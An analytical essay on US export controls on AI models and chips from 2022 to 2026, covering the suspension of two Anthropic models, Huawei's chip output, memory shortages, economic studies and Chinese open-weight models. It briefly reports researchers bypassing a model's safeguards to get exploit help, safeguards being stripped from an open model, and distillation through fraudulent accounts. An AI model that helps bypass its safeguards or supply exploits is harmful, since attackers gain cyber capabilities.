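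On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a firm needs a licence for something no published rule restricts. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chips for China, but this one was unprecedented in breadth. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

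Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government did not publish its own evidence when it sent the letter.

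The restrictions ended quickly. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, a date also given in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

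### The dispute over controlling access

According to Mayer Brown, the letter's legal basis was section 1758, the 2018 provision on emerging and foundational technologies, and a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a licence requirement for every foreigner. The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions on cloud services.

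A customer with developers in Canada soon challenged the order in court, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Anthropic complied with the order but objected that the same standard would stop almost all new releases, because no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*).

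The French president said that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation, where the possibility that the United States could deny others the use of GPS was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo. Building a leading AI model is harder than signing up for one, but a country can turn to models with published weights, many of which are Chinese.

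China's draft rules of October 2026 take nearly the opposite approach to the American letter. They allow online use but restrict the transfer of the model itself, which protects know-how. The letter makes more sense if the danger is what an attacker could do with the model, since that requires only access. But a user's nationality is a poor guide to that danger, and the letter left American criminals free to use the model until Anthropic withdrew it.

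In November 2026 BIS also removed the Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights. The June letter is no longer in force, but the government still influences who gets the most capable models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. By October the administration had a broader framework for new models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments.

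## 2022 to 2026: What happened to China's supply of computing power

China had a small share of the world's AI computing power after four years of chip export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The estimate dates from October 2026, draws on customs and production data, and includes the chips China makes itself.

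Other counts differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That was less than any one of the top American cloud companies owned, and the Chinese share had been falling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's total.

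According to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), China reported at an official conference in 2025 that it had 788 exaflops (billion billion 16-bit operations per second) of computing power as of that June. About 800,000 Nvidia H100s would have the same peak speed. Tao also cites an older Epoch AI estimate that China had roughly 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. The later figure of 10 percent comes from a new method, so the difference doesn't measure how much China's share has fallen.

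Smuggling makes all these figures uncertain. Given Epoch AI's range for diverted chips, China could have had a total of about 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) bases its Chinese figures on known data centres and treats them as a minimum because they cover only verified systems.

### Huawei's output

SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, with the 2025 total including 653,000 of the newer 910C. Epoch AI has almost the same figure for 2025 and expects about 1.5 million in 2026.

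These numbers are far higher than American officials expected. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed 800,000, a deliberately aggressive figure that now looks about right. But many of the chips contained foreign parts. TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei, and much of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from South Korea.

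The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. The last column converts each chip to H100-equivalents using its peak speed.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

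Huawei's total, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, is less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges, Huawei would reach 6 percent of Nvidia's total.

The number of Huawei's chips nearly doubles in 2026, but their total computing power grows by only about half, because each 950 has less than a 910C. (This assumes the older 910B has half the power of a 910C, which gives about 580,000 H100-equivalents for 2025.) Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Unless other Chinese designers or imports make up the difference, China's share of the worldwide total will keep falling even as its output rises.

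### Processors and yield

Each of Huawei's Ascend AI chips needs working processor dies, memory, and a package that joins them, so the scarcest of these limits how many Huawei can make. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that can make 7-nanometre-class chips, and many of those it makes are defective because it has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

Large dies suffer most, because each one is more likely to contain a defect. A standard approximation is:

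yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area in square centimetres)

Huawei gave up some computing power per chip to get many more chips, reducing its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 percent of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer would produce about 19 good dies for the 910C or 62 for the 950.

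An essay defending the controls, published by the Asia Society, reports that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class chips cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and have about a third of the yield. SMIC also has other customers for its best production lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the capacity of those lines as a more immediate limit on China's AI chips than design skill.

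### Why memory runs out first

A shortage of memory limits how much Huawei can benefit from SMIC's capacity. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American limits of December 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to replace them. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. But a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so much of the increase in 2026 will reach customers only in 2027.

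*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, so Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM may be too high. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship AI chip will rely largely on South Korean HBM because Chinese suppliers can't make enough.

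Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The controls are only part of the cause, because memory is scarce worldwide. Even Nvidia plans to use less of it in a future chip.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia would produce almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. It gets this figure by multiplying Nvidia's two advantages: about 73 times as much usable HBM, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of it. By 2028, it expects the advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times and the advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power.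 Huawei's main obstacle would then be SMIC's manufacturing process, which fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

### Comparing Ascend and Nvidia chips

The 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. The table compares it with other chips. The B300's TPP in the table is slightly lower than the figure Del Sozzo and colleagues used, because Epoch AI lists a lower speed for the chip.

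| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth in GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,700 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 |

The 950DT has about 15 percent of the B300's TPP but half its memory bandwidth, so it is much more competitive for running models than for training them. Epoch AI calculated that the two chips offered equal bandwidth per dollar, assuming the 950DT cost $20,000. At the reported price of more than $37,000, it offers about half as much.

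Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 910Cs and has a combined TPP of about 4.9 million, while an Nvidia rack with 72 B300s has 3.9 million. But Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips, which is a drawback when chips are scarce.

Peak figures also overstate how close Huawei's chips come to Nvidia's in practice. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance, although its TPP is about 80 percent as high. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

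The 950DT would be in the strictest US export class if an American company made it, so China already has a chip above the US limit. The Stanford researchers' 1995 test, under which such a limit would serve little purpose, doesn't apply well to AI chips, because training and serving large models takes many thousands of chips and China can't make enough of them.

### Shortages at Chinese AI companies

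DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its main constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in the December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, cut daily sign-ups for its coding service to 20 percent of their previous number after demand overwhelmed its servers. The cut is stronger evidence of a shortage than a statement in a paper, because companies seldom turn customers away without a good reason.

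*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but the timing depends on how many Huawei can make. The order equals half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run models, not train them.

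Existing Chinese sites are also small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in the same region with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Some Chinese companies give a more optimistic account. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, though few companies may be able to afford it.

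American policy only partly explains the shortage. Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips add to it, and American companies also complain that they can't get enough chips.

### How far Chinese models trail

In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, and leading American laboratories had stronger models that they hadn't released. The gap was much smaller than one might expect from the difference in computing power.

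One reason is that a laboratory needs only part of its country's chips to train a model, so a Chinese developer can concentrate its chips on a single project. A follower can also copy methods that others have shown to work, and so avoid many failed experiments.

The gap is probably larger in how many people each country's companies can serve. The Asia Society essay argues that the controls affect running models for customers around the world more than building good ones. It also says that Chinese models account for nearly 30 percent of worldwide use of open-source AI. But anyone can run an open model on their own chips, so this figure reflects the models' popularity rather than Chinese companies' capacity to serve them.

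### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

The Asia Society has published both sides of this argument. The essay defending the controls says that China had been pursuing chip self-sufficiency since 2014, so the United States didn't create that ambition. It also argues that the controls forced Chinese developers to use worse chips or rent foreign ones just as demand for AI was taking off, and that their complaints show the policy is working.

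Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls sped up Chinese investment and gave Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. He adds that the controls led Beijing to restrict rare earths, and that American firms lost sight of developments in Chinese factories after withdrawing their engineers. He asks, "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?" and complains that officials never did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rules.

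SMIC's results seem to support Triolo. The company had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026, with 93.7 percent of its capacity in use. James (2026) says in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the sanctions have given SMIC a captive market for AI chips. Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of its revenue in the following quarter, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Industry observers quoted in the article call the shift to domestic chips irreversible.

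However, the products that SMIC named as sources of its unexpected growth were mostly controllers, power-management chips and specialised memory. These go into AI servers but don't do the main calculations. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that Chinese factories are running full and profitably on older chips but haven't closed the gap in lithography, precise measurement or the most advanced processes.

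The disagreement is partly about different controls. The ban on Nvidia chips could have increased demand for Chinese chips, while the limits on HBM and lithography machines kept China's chip industry small.

### What China would have had without controls

It is hard to estimate how much computing power China would have had without U.S. restrictions. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese buyers had received a fifth of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026, they would have about 4.6 million more H100-equivalents, roughly five times Huawei's output. On this estimate, China would have lost more computing power from the controls than it gained in 2026, even if Huawei's entire AI chip business existed only because of them.

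The estimate is crude because much of Nvidia's earlier revenue came from gaming, and American demand has grown enormously since. Beijing might also have protected Huawei anyway, as it has since 2025. But even a tenth of Nvidia's output would be more than twice what Huawei makes.

Triolo's argument is stronger over a longer period, because factories and skilled engineers remain useful for decades. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production. It estimates Nvidia's 2028 output at close to 100 million, and a fifth of that would exceed Huawei's 2030 total. China might accept having less computing power in return for a supply that Washington can't cut off.

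Comparing types of equipment could provide better evidence. If controls drive Chinese substitution, Chinese toolmakers should advance fastest where the restrictions are tightest. But some are also advancing where foreign tools remain available. Naura, for example, introduced a machine for bonding chips together in March 2026, although American rules do not restrict most such equipment. This only slightly weakens Triolo's case, because fear of future controls might explain it.

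The end of the HBM stockpile will be another test of the memory controls. If Ascend production falls or stalls in 2027, the controls were a real limit whose effect the stockpile had masked. If CXMT fills the gap sooner than expected, the controls will have delayed China less than their supporters hoped.

### Better algorithms and chip limits

Improved training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, operations in two years. This is slightly fewer than the estimated number used to train DeepSeek's V3 in 2024.

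Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The AI Diffusion Rule and China's draft export list both used 10^26 operations as a threshold, so such rules can miss some of the most capable models.

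Chip limits don't prevent Chinese companies from getting enough computing power for a leading model's final training run. Several Chinese internet companies each reportedly received about 10,000 H200s, which could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. The companies would still need methods as good as Anthropic's, some of which Anthropic doesn't publish.

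Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Scarcity can push engineers towards efficiency, as it did at DeepSeek, but they still need chips to test ideas, most of which fail, before a final training run. A laboratory with more chips can therefore find better algorithms sooner, so limits on chips may also slow the algorithmic progress that is expected to make those limits irrelevant.

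Whether better algorithms defeat the controls depends on what the controls are for. If officials want to keep a particular ability from China, such as finding software flaws automatically, a sixfold annual improvement in algorithms means that a fixed chip limit only delays it. If they want the largest possible lead, which Sullivan said was the goal, better algorithms don't necessarily defeat the controls, because they help both countries. A laboratory with seven times as many chips as its rival still has seven times the effective computing power if both use the same algorithms, and a larger advantage if it keeps its best ones secret.

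## 2022 to 2026: What happened to firms, research and technology transfer

Export controls take customers away from some firms and suppliers away from others. Economists have measured both kinds of loss, mostly by comparing affected firms with similar unaffected ones. These studies show fairly well which firms lost business, but they can't show whether the loss was worth it because they don't estimate the value of the military advantage that governments hope to protect.

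### What American suppliers lost

An early estimate came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) looked up the suppliers of 732 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List or two related lists. They compared the American suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industries that also exported to China but had no listed customer.

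In the 20 days after BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by about 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain. The average loss in market value was $857 million, or roughly $130 billion across 156 suppliers. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent relative to comparable firms, and their employment by 6.6 percent, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. In the three years after a listing, they did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

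The suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese firms than comparable exporters did, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared that these other buyers would resell to listed firms or be listed themselves.

The $130 billion is investors' immediate judgement of the damage, not a measured loss of profits. It combines their reactions to events from 2010 to 2022, so it is weak evidence about the AI chip limits that began in October 2022. The study also didn't measure research spending, which matters most to the argument that controls weaken American technology.

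Using US export records, Basker and Kamal (2026) found in *CTRL+EXP+DEL* that the 2014 US controls on exports to Russia had similar side effects. Affected firms also exported less of other products and to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share of US exports under control doubled between 2010 and 2024, so these losses now affect more trade.

Some foreign competitors gained. The New York Fed team found that non-American firms supplying listed Chinese companies earned more revenue after the listing, especially if they were based in countries allied with the United States. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found in monthly trade data that US chip exports fell after American controls, while the EU, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment. Some of that increase was probably due to Chinese stockpiling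 before allied controls took effect, so it may not last.

### What Chinese firms lost and learned

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses the accounts of public and private companies from 2012 to 2024. It estimates that being on the Entity List reduces a Chinese firm's revenue by 58 percent, its employment by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent. It finds no significant effect on solvency, so listed firms generally shrink but survive.

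These figures probably overstate the loss to China as a whole. The researchers, who work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, could not see whether listed firms had moved business into new companies. For example, China did not lose the revenue that Huawei gave up by selling Honor.

Controls can also push Chinese firms to do more research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule on exports that could help China's military. BIS had planned to cover 77 customs categories but dropped 18 after a review, so the study could compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the goods BIS dropped.

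| Outcome for importers of controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of those goods from the United States | −89.5 percent |
| Imports of those goods from all countries | −55.4 percent |
| Research spending | +49.1 percent |
| Patent applications | +41.3 percent |
| Active inventors | +30.4 percent |

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded even more strongly, filing more than four times as many patent applications in related technologies. This is some of the best evidence for Triolo's view that controls speed up Chinese innovation.

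It doesn't show that the affected firms were better off. They bought far fewer of the controlled goods from all foreign sources combined and had to spend more on research to cope. Patent applications also measure activity better than quality. BIS considered military value and whether other countries could supply the goods when it chose the 18 categories to drop, so Beijing may already have been giving more support to the technologies that stayed under control. The 2007 rule was also unlike a ban on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which a chipmaker can't replace with a few years of extra research.

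The evidence on firms named on the Entity List is less consistent. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which listing led to more research and patents, but in other patent data, both the number and quality of applications appear to have fallen. A firm that loses half its revenue may want to do more research but be unable to pay for it.

### Which goods are worth restricting

If controls are this costly, governments need a way to decide which goods justify them. The usual test is military usefulness, but ordinary goods such as boots and bread also meet it. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) argues that many military goods are not strategic. To be strategic, an asset must be important, and there must be a reason markets won't protect the national interest, such as dependence on a foreign supplier that could cut off deliveries.

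Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, turn a similar idea into a formula. They ask what export tax a government should set if it cares about both its citizens' consumption and its military strength relative to a rival. Leaving out the part of the tax that simply exploits market power, the formula is roughly:

tax as a share of the taxed price = (w × M − D) ÷ s

M is the share of the good's sales that ends up with the rival's military, directly or through other products. D is the share that comes back to the exporting country inside imports. The variable w is the weight the government gives to military competition, and s measures how easily buyers can switch to another supplier.

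In Alekseev and Lin's example, 20 cents of each dollar of American chips sold to China goes to the Chinese military, and 10 cents returns to the United States in electronics. If w, the weight the government puts on military competition, is 1 and s, which measures how easily buyers can switch, is 2, the formula gives a tax of (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 2, or 5 percent of the taxed price. Doubling w raises the tax to 15 percent. With s at 5 and w back at 1, the tax is 2 percent, because a high tax on a good that China can easily replace would cost American sellers a lot of money and have little effect on the Chinese military.

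Governments seldom tax strategic exports in this way. If they can choose only between free trade and a ban, then under the theory a ban is better once the ideal tax is high enough. The 25 percent charge on the H200 is closer to the formula, but the Trump administration presented it as America's share of the sales rather than as a way to discourage them.

To rank goods, Alekseev and Lin divide the share of each good that reaches the US military by how easily buyers can switch suppliers. They use American purchases because existing controls distort trade with China. Data on sales to China would not show that nuclear warheads are military goods, for example, because the United States sells China none. The table shows some of the 15 highest scores.

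| Good | Score | Implied export tax | On the EU dual-use or weapons list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium powder, one type | 0.66 | 196 percent | Yes |
| Warships | 0.58 | 136 percent | Yes |
| Tanks | 0.56 | 129 percent | Yes |
| Cruise ships and ferries | 0.40 | 67 percent | Yes |
| Floating drilling platforms | 0.36 | 57 percent | No |
| Aircraft engine parts | 0.29 | 40 percent | Yes |

Aluminium powder is an ingredient of solid rocket fuel, so its place at the top makes sense. The high score for cruise ships is less convincing. It is probably there because the method starts from whole industries, and shipyards also build for the navy.

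Actual lists follow the ranking loosely. The chance that the EU treated a good as dual-use in 2018 rises from 5 percent at the bottom of the ranking to 50 percent at the top. For American export restrictions after 2022, it rises from 9 to 50 percent. The ranking predicts the lists much better than a simple count of military sales does.

The lists have also spread to more ordinary products. The number of customs categories the EU links to dual-use goods rose from about 600 to 1,200 over roughly 15 years. In 2022 the additions included air conditioners and refrigerators, and the average military score of the listed goods fell. In the theory, this is a reasonable response to a more dangerous world, because a higher w justifies restricting goods with less military use. But an overcautious government would make the same additions, so the theory can't be used to separate good additions from bad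 ones without an independent estimate of the danger.

Chips rank lower on Alekseev and Lin's score than their place in current policy suggests. The EU put semiconductors in the top tier of its list of goods that Russia needs for the battlefield and radio electronics in the second, but radio electronics score higher than semiconductors. Alekseev and Lin explain that armies can often use civilian chips and can easily stockpile them, though they allow that Nvidia's AI chips may be a chokepoint for innovation.

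The score provides little information about AI chips in particular, because it relies on what the US military bought around 2018, before the recent growth of AI, and on customs categories that can group an H200 with a washing machine controller. Officials can use it to compare chips with ships, but they still need a measure such as TPP to decide which chips to restrict.

Alekseev and Lin also simulated a conflict between the United States and China. When the United States set export taxes alone, it gained a military advantage of 1.7 percent, slightly less than China gained from its own taxes. When allies joined, the American effect became three times as large as China's. Smuggling more than halved the effects. The exact numbers depend on strong assumptions, including that the rest of the world has no military forces, but the results support Washington's efforts to get allies to adopt controls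 and to prevent diversion.

### How know-how moves with people

A company can also transfer technology without shipping anything. Under the US deemed-export rule, showing controlled know-how or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Iran who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

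A US company that needs a licence to send a technical manual to Shanghai may also need one before showing it to a Chinese engineer who works in California on a visa. BIS left these "deemed exports" out of its main licence requirements for AI chips. Unless some other control applied, the engineer could therefore work on a chip design that the company was not allowed to send to China. This helped American companies keep foreign staff, at the risk that some would later take their knowledge home.

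The October 2022 limits on US persons cover movement in the other direction by restricting what Americans may do for advanced Chinese chip plants. Neither rule covers most hiring between foreign companies. Liang Mong Song, a former TSMC research executive who had also worked for Samsung, became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017 and led its development of more advanced processes. In March 2025, Taiwanese authorities said they were investigating 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, for illegally poaching engineers. An experienced engineer can bring the kind of manufacturing know-how that the Bucy report identified as most important, and officials can't inspect it at a border.

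China's share of top AI researchers rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. These figures come from the think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, which covers researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and counts them by where they worked. The chip limits can't explain the change because they began only in 2022. China was training many more researchers, and American visa rules and investigations of Chinese-born scientists may have encouraged some to leave or stay away.

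Zegart and Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 DeepSeek researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025). More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Time in the United States was useful to some of them, but stricter US rules for foreign researchers would not have stopped DeepSeek from hiring most of its team.

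### Joint research and patents

Researchers also pass on knowledge when they write papers together. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. The slowdown began before the chip limits and coincided with the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about the effects of export controls.

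American export controls generally exempt fundamental research, but governments can still withdraw official support from joint projects. In December 2024, the United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

Patents show a clearer change. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent fields affected by American restrictions with unaffected fields. American applications to the Chinese patent office fell by 12 to 40 percent in the restricted fields relative to the others, while applications from other foreign countries did not fall significantly. The fall may reflect lost business more than a reduced flow of knowledge to China, because companies mostly file where they expect to sell, and Chinese engineers can read the inventions described in American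 patents online.

It is also unclear how much China still depends on American research. Citations are a poor guide because studies that use them have covered only about 1 percent of Chinese patents. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) instead matches scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to the papers where they probably originated, and reports that China relies increasingly on its own science. A shared phrase doesn't prove that an inventor read a particular paper. But if the finding is right, limits on scientific exchange will slow China less than they once would have, and American scientists have more to lose from them.

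### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, generally fall under the exemption for published technology. A licensing office couldn't recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. China's draft AI controls would not restrict public models either. The exemption once mainly helped American technology spread abroad, but Chinese developers now publish many of the best open models, so know-how also moves from China to American companies.

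On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on US companies' use of Chinese AI models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and inventory. The committees found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough to compete with leading American systems.

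Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, where one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post on a House report. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so their use of Chinese models brings in technology without appearing in trade statistics.

The Entity List doesn't prevent this, because it restricts what firms may send to a listed company, not what they may download from it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but Americans can still use its open models. The House report says an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. It also says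 users could strip out the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

The chairs also say that some of this technology was originally American. They cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, transfers some of what a developer has learned without anyone stealing its model's weights. Chip controls can't stop this. American developers can block suspicious accounts, but they still need to sell access to ordinary customers.

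The chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove. The comparison fits the risk of hidden flaws, since companies may build a model into other products without recording where it came from. It fits the risk of dependence less well, because Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep working if Alibaba stopped publishing models, whereas a carmaker that runs out of Nexperia's chips has to stop production. American companies could still lose access to better versions, and according to the report, some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

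The committees made 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and supporting American open models. A ban would protect government systems but would not affect most private use. American open models would do more to change companies' choices, because the report found that they adopted Chinese models mainly for price and performance.

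### Did lost sales reduce American research?

American chip companies have long argued that controls will eventually weaken the technology they are supposed to protect. Firms fund research from revenue, so losing sales in China would leave them with less to spend on the next generation of chips. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, models four cases, from limits based on the Entity List to a complete ban on chip sales to China. It projects that a complete ban would eliminate almost 500,000 jobs in industries that depend on chipmaking. The projection is based on assumed losses in China rather than on what has happened.

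So far, Nvidia's results contradict the industry's argument. On 17 November 2026, the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, with almost none of it from licensed chip sales to China. The $50 billion a year that Jensen Huang estimated China could be worth is about 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate. Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025, as the controls tightened.

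While supply is short, a ban on sales to China mostly changes who gets the chips, since a chip sold in Shanghai is one fewer for a customer in Texas. Nvidia would have earned even more with China, as industry can argue, only if it could have made more chips.

In 2024, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* also found no substantial evidence of harm, based on research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 from 30 leading American and allied chip companies. This is consistent with the losses in the New York Fed study, because an AI boom can raise spending across the industry while a particular supplier loses its best customer and never replaces it.

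The argument is more plausible for companies that make chipmaking machines. Unlike Nvidia, they have depended on Chinese factories for a large share of their sales, and they compete with Japanese and European firms that have faced lighter rules. Their losses are also more likely to be permanent, because a Chinese factory that has spent years adapting its production to a domestic machine has little reason to switch back. For Nvidia, the argument will be tested when demand for AI chips slows and the company has spare chips that it could have sold to China.
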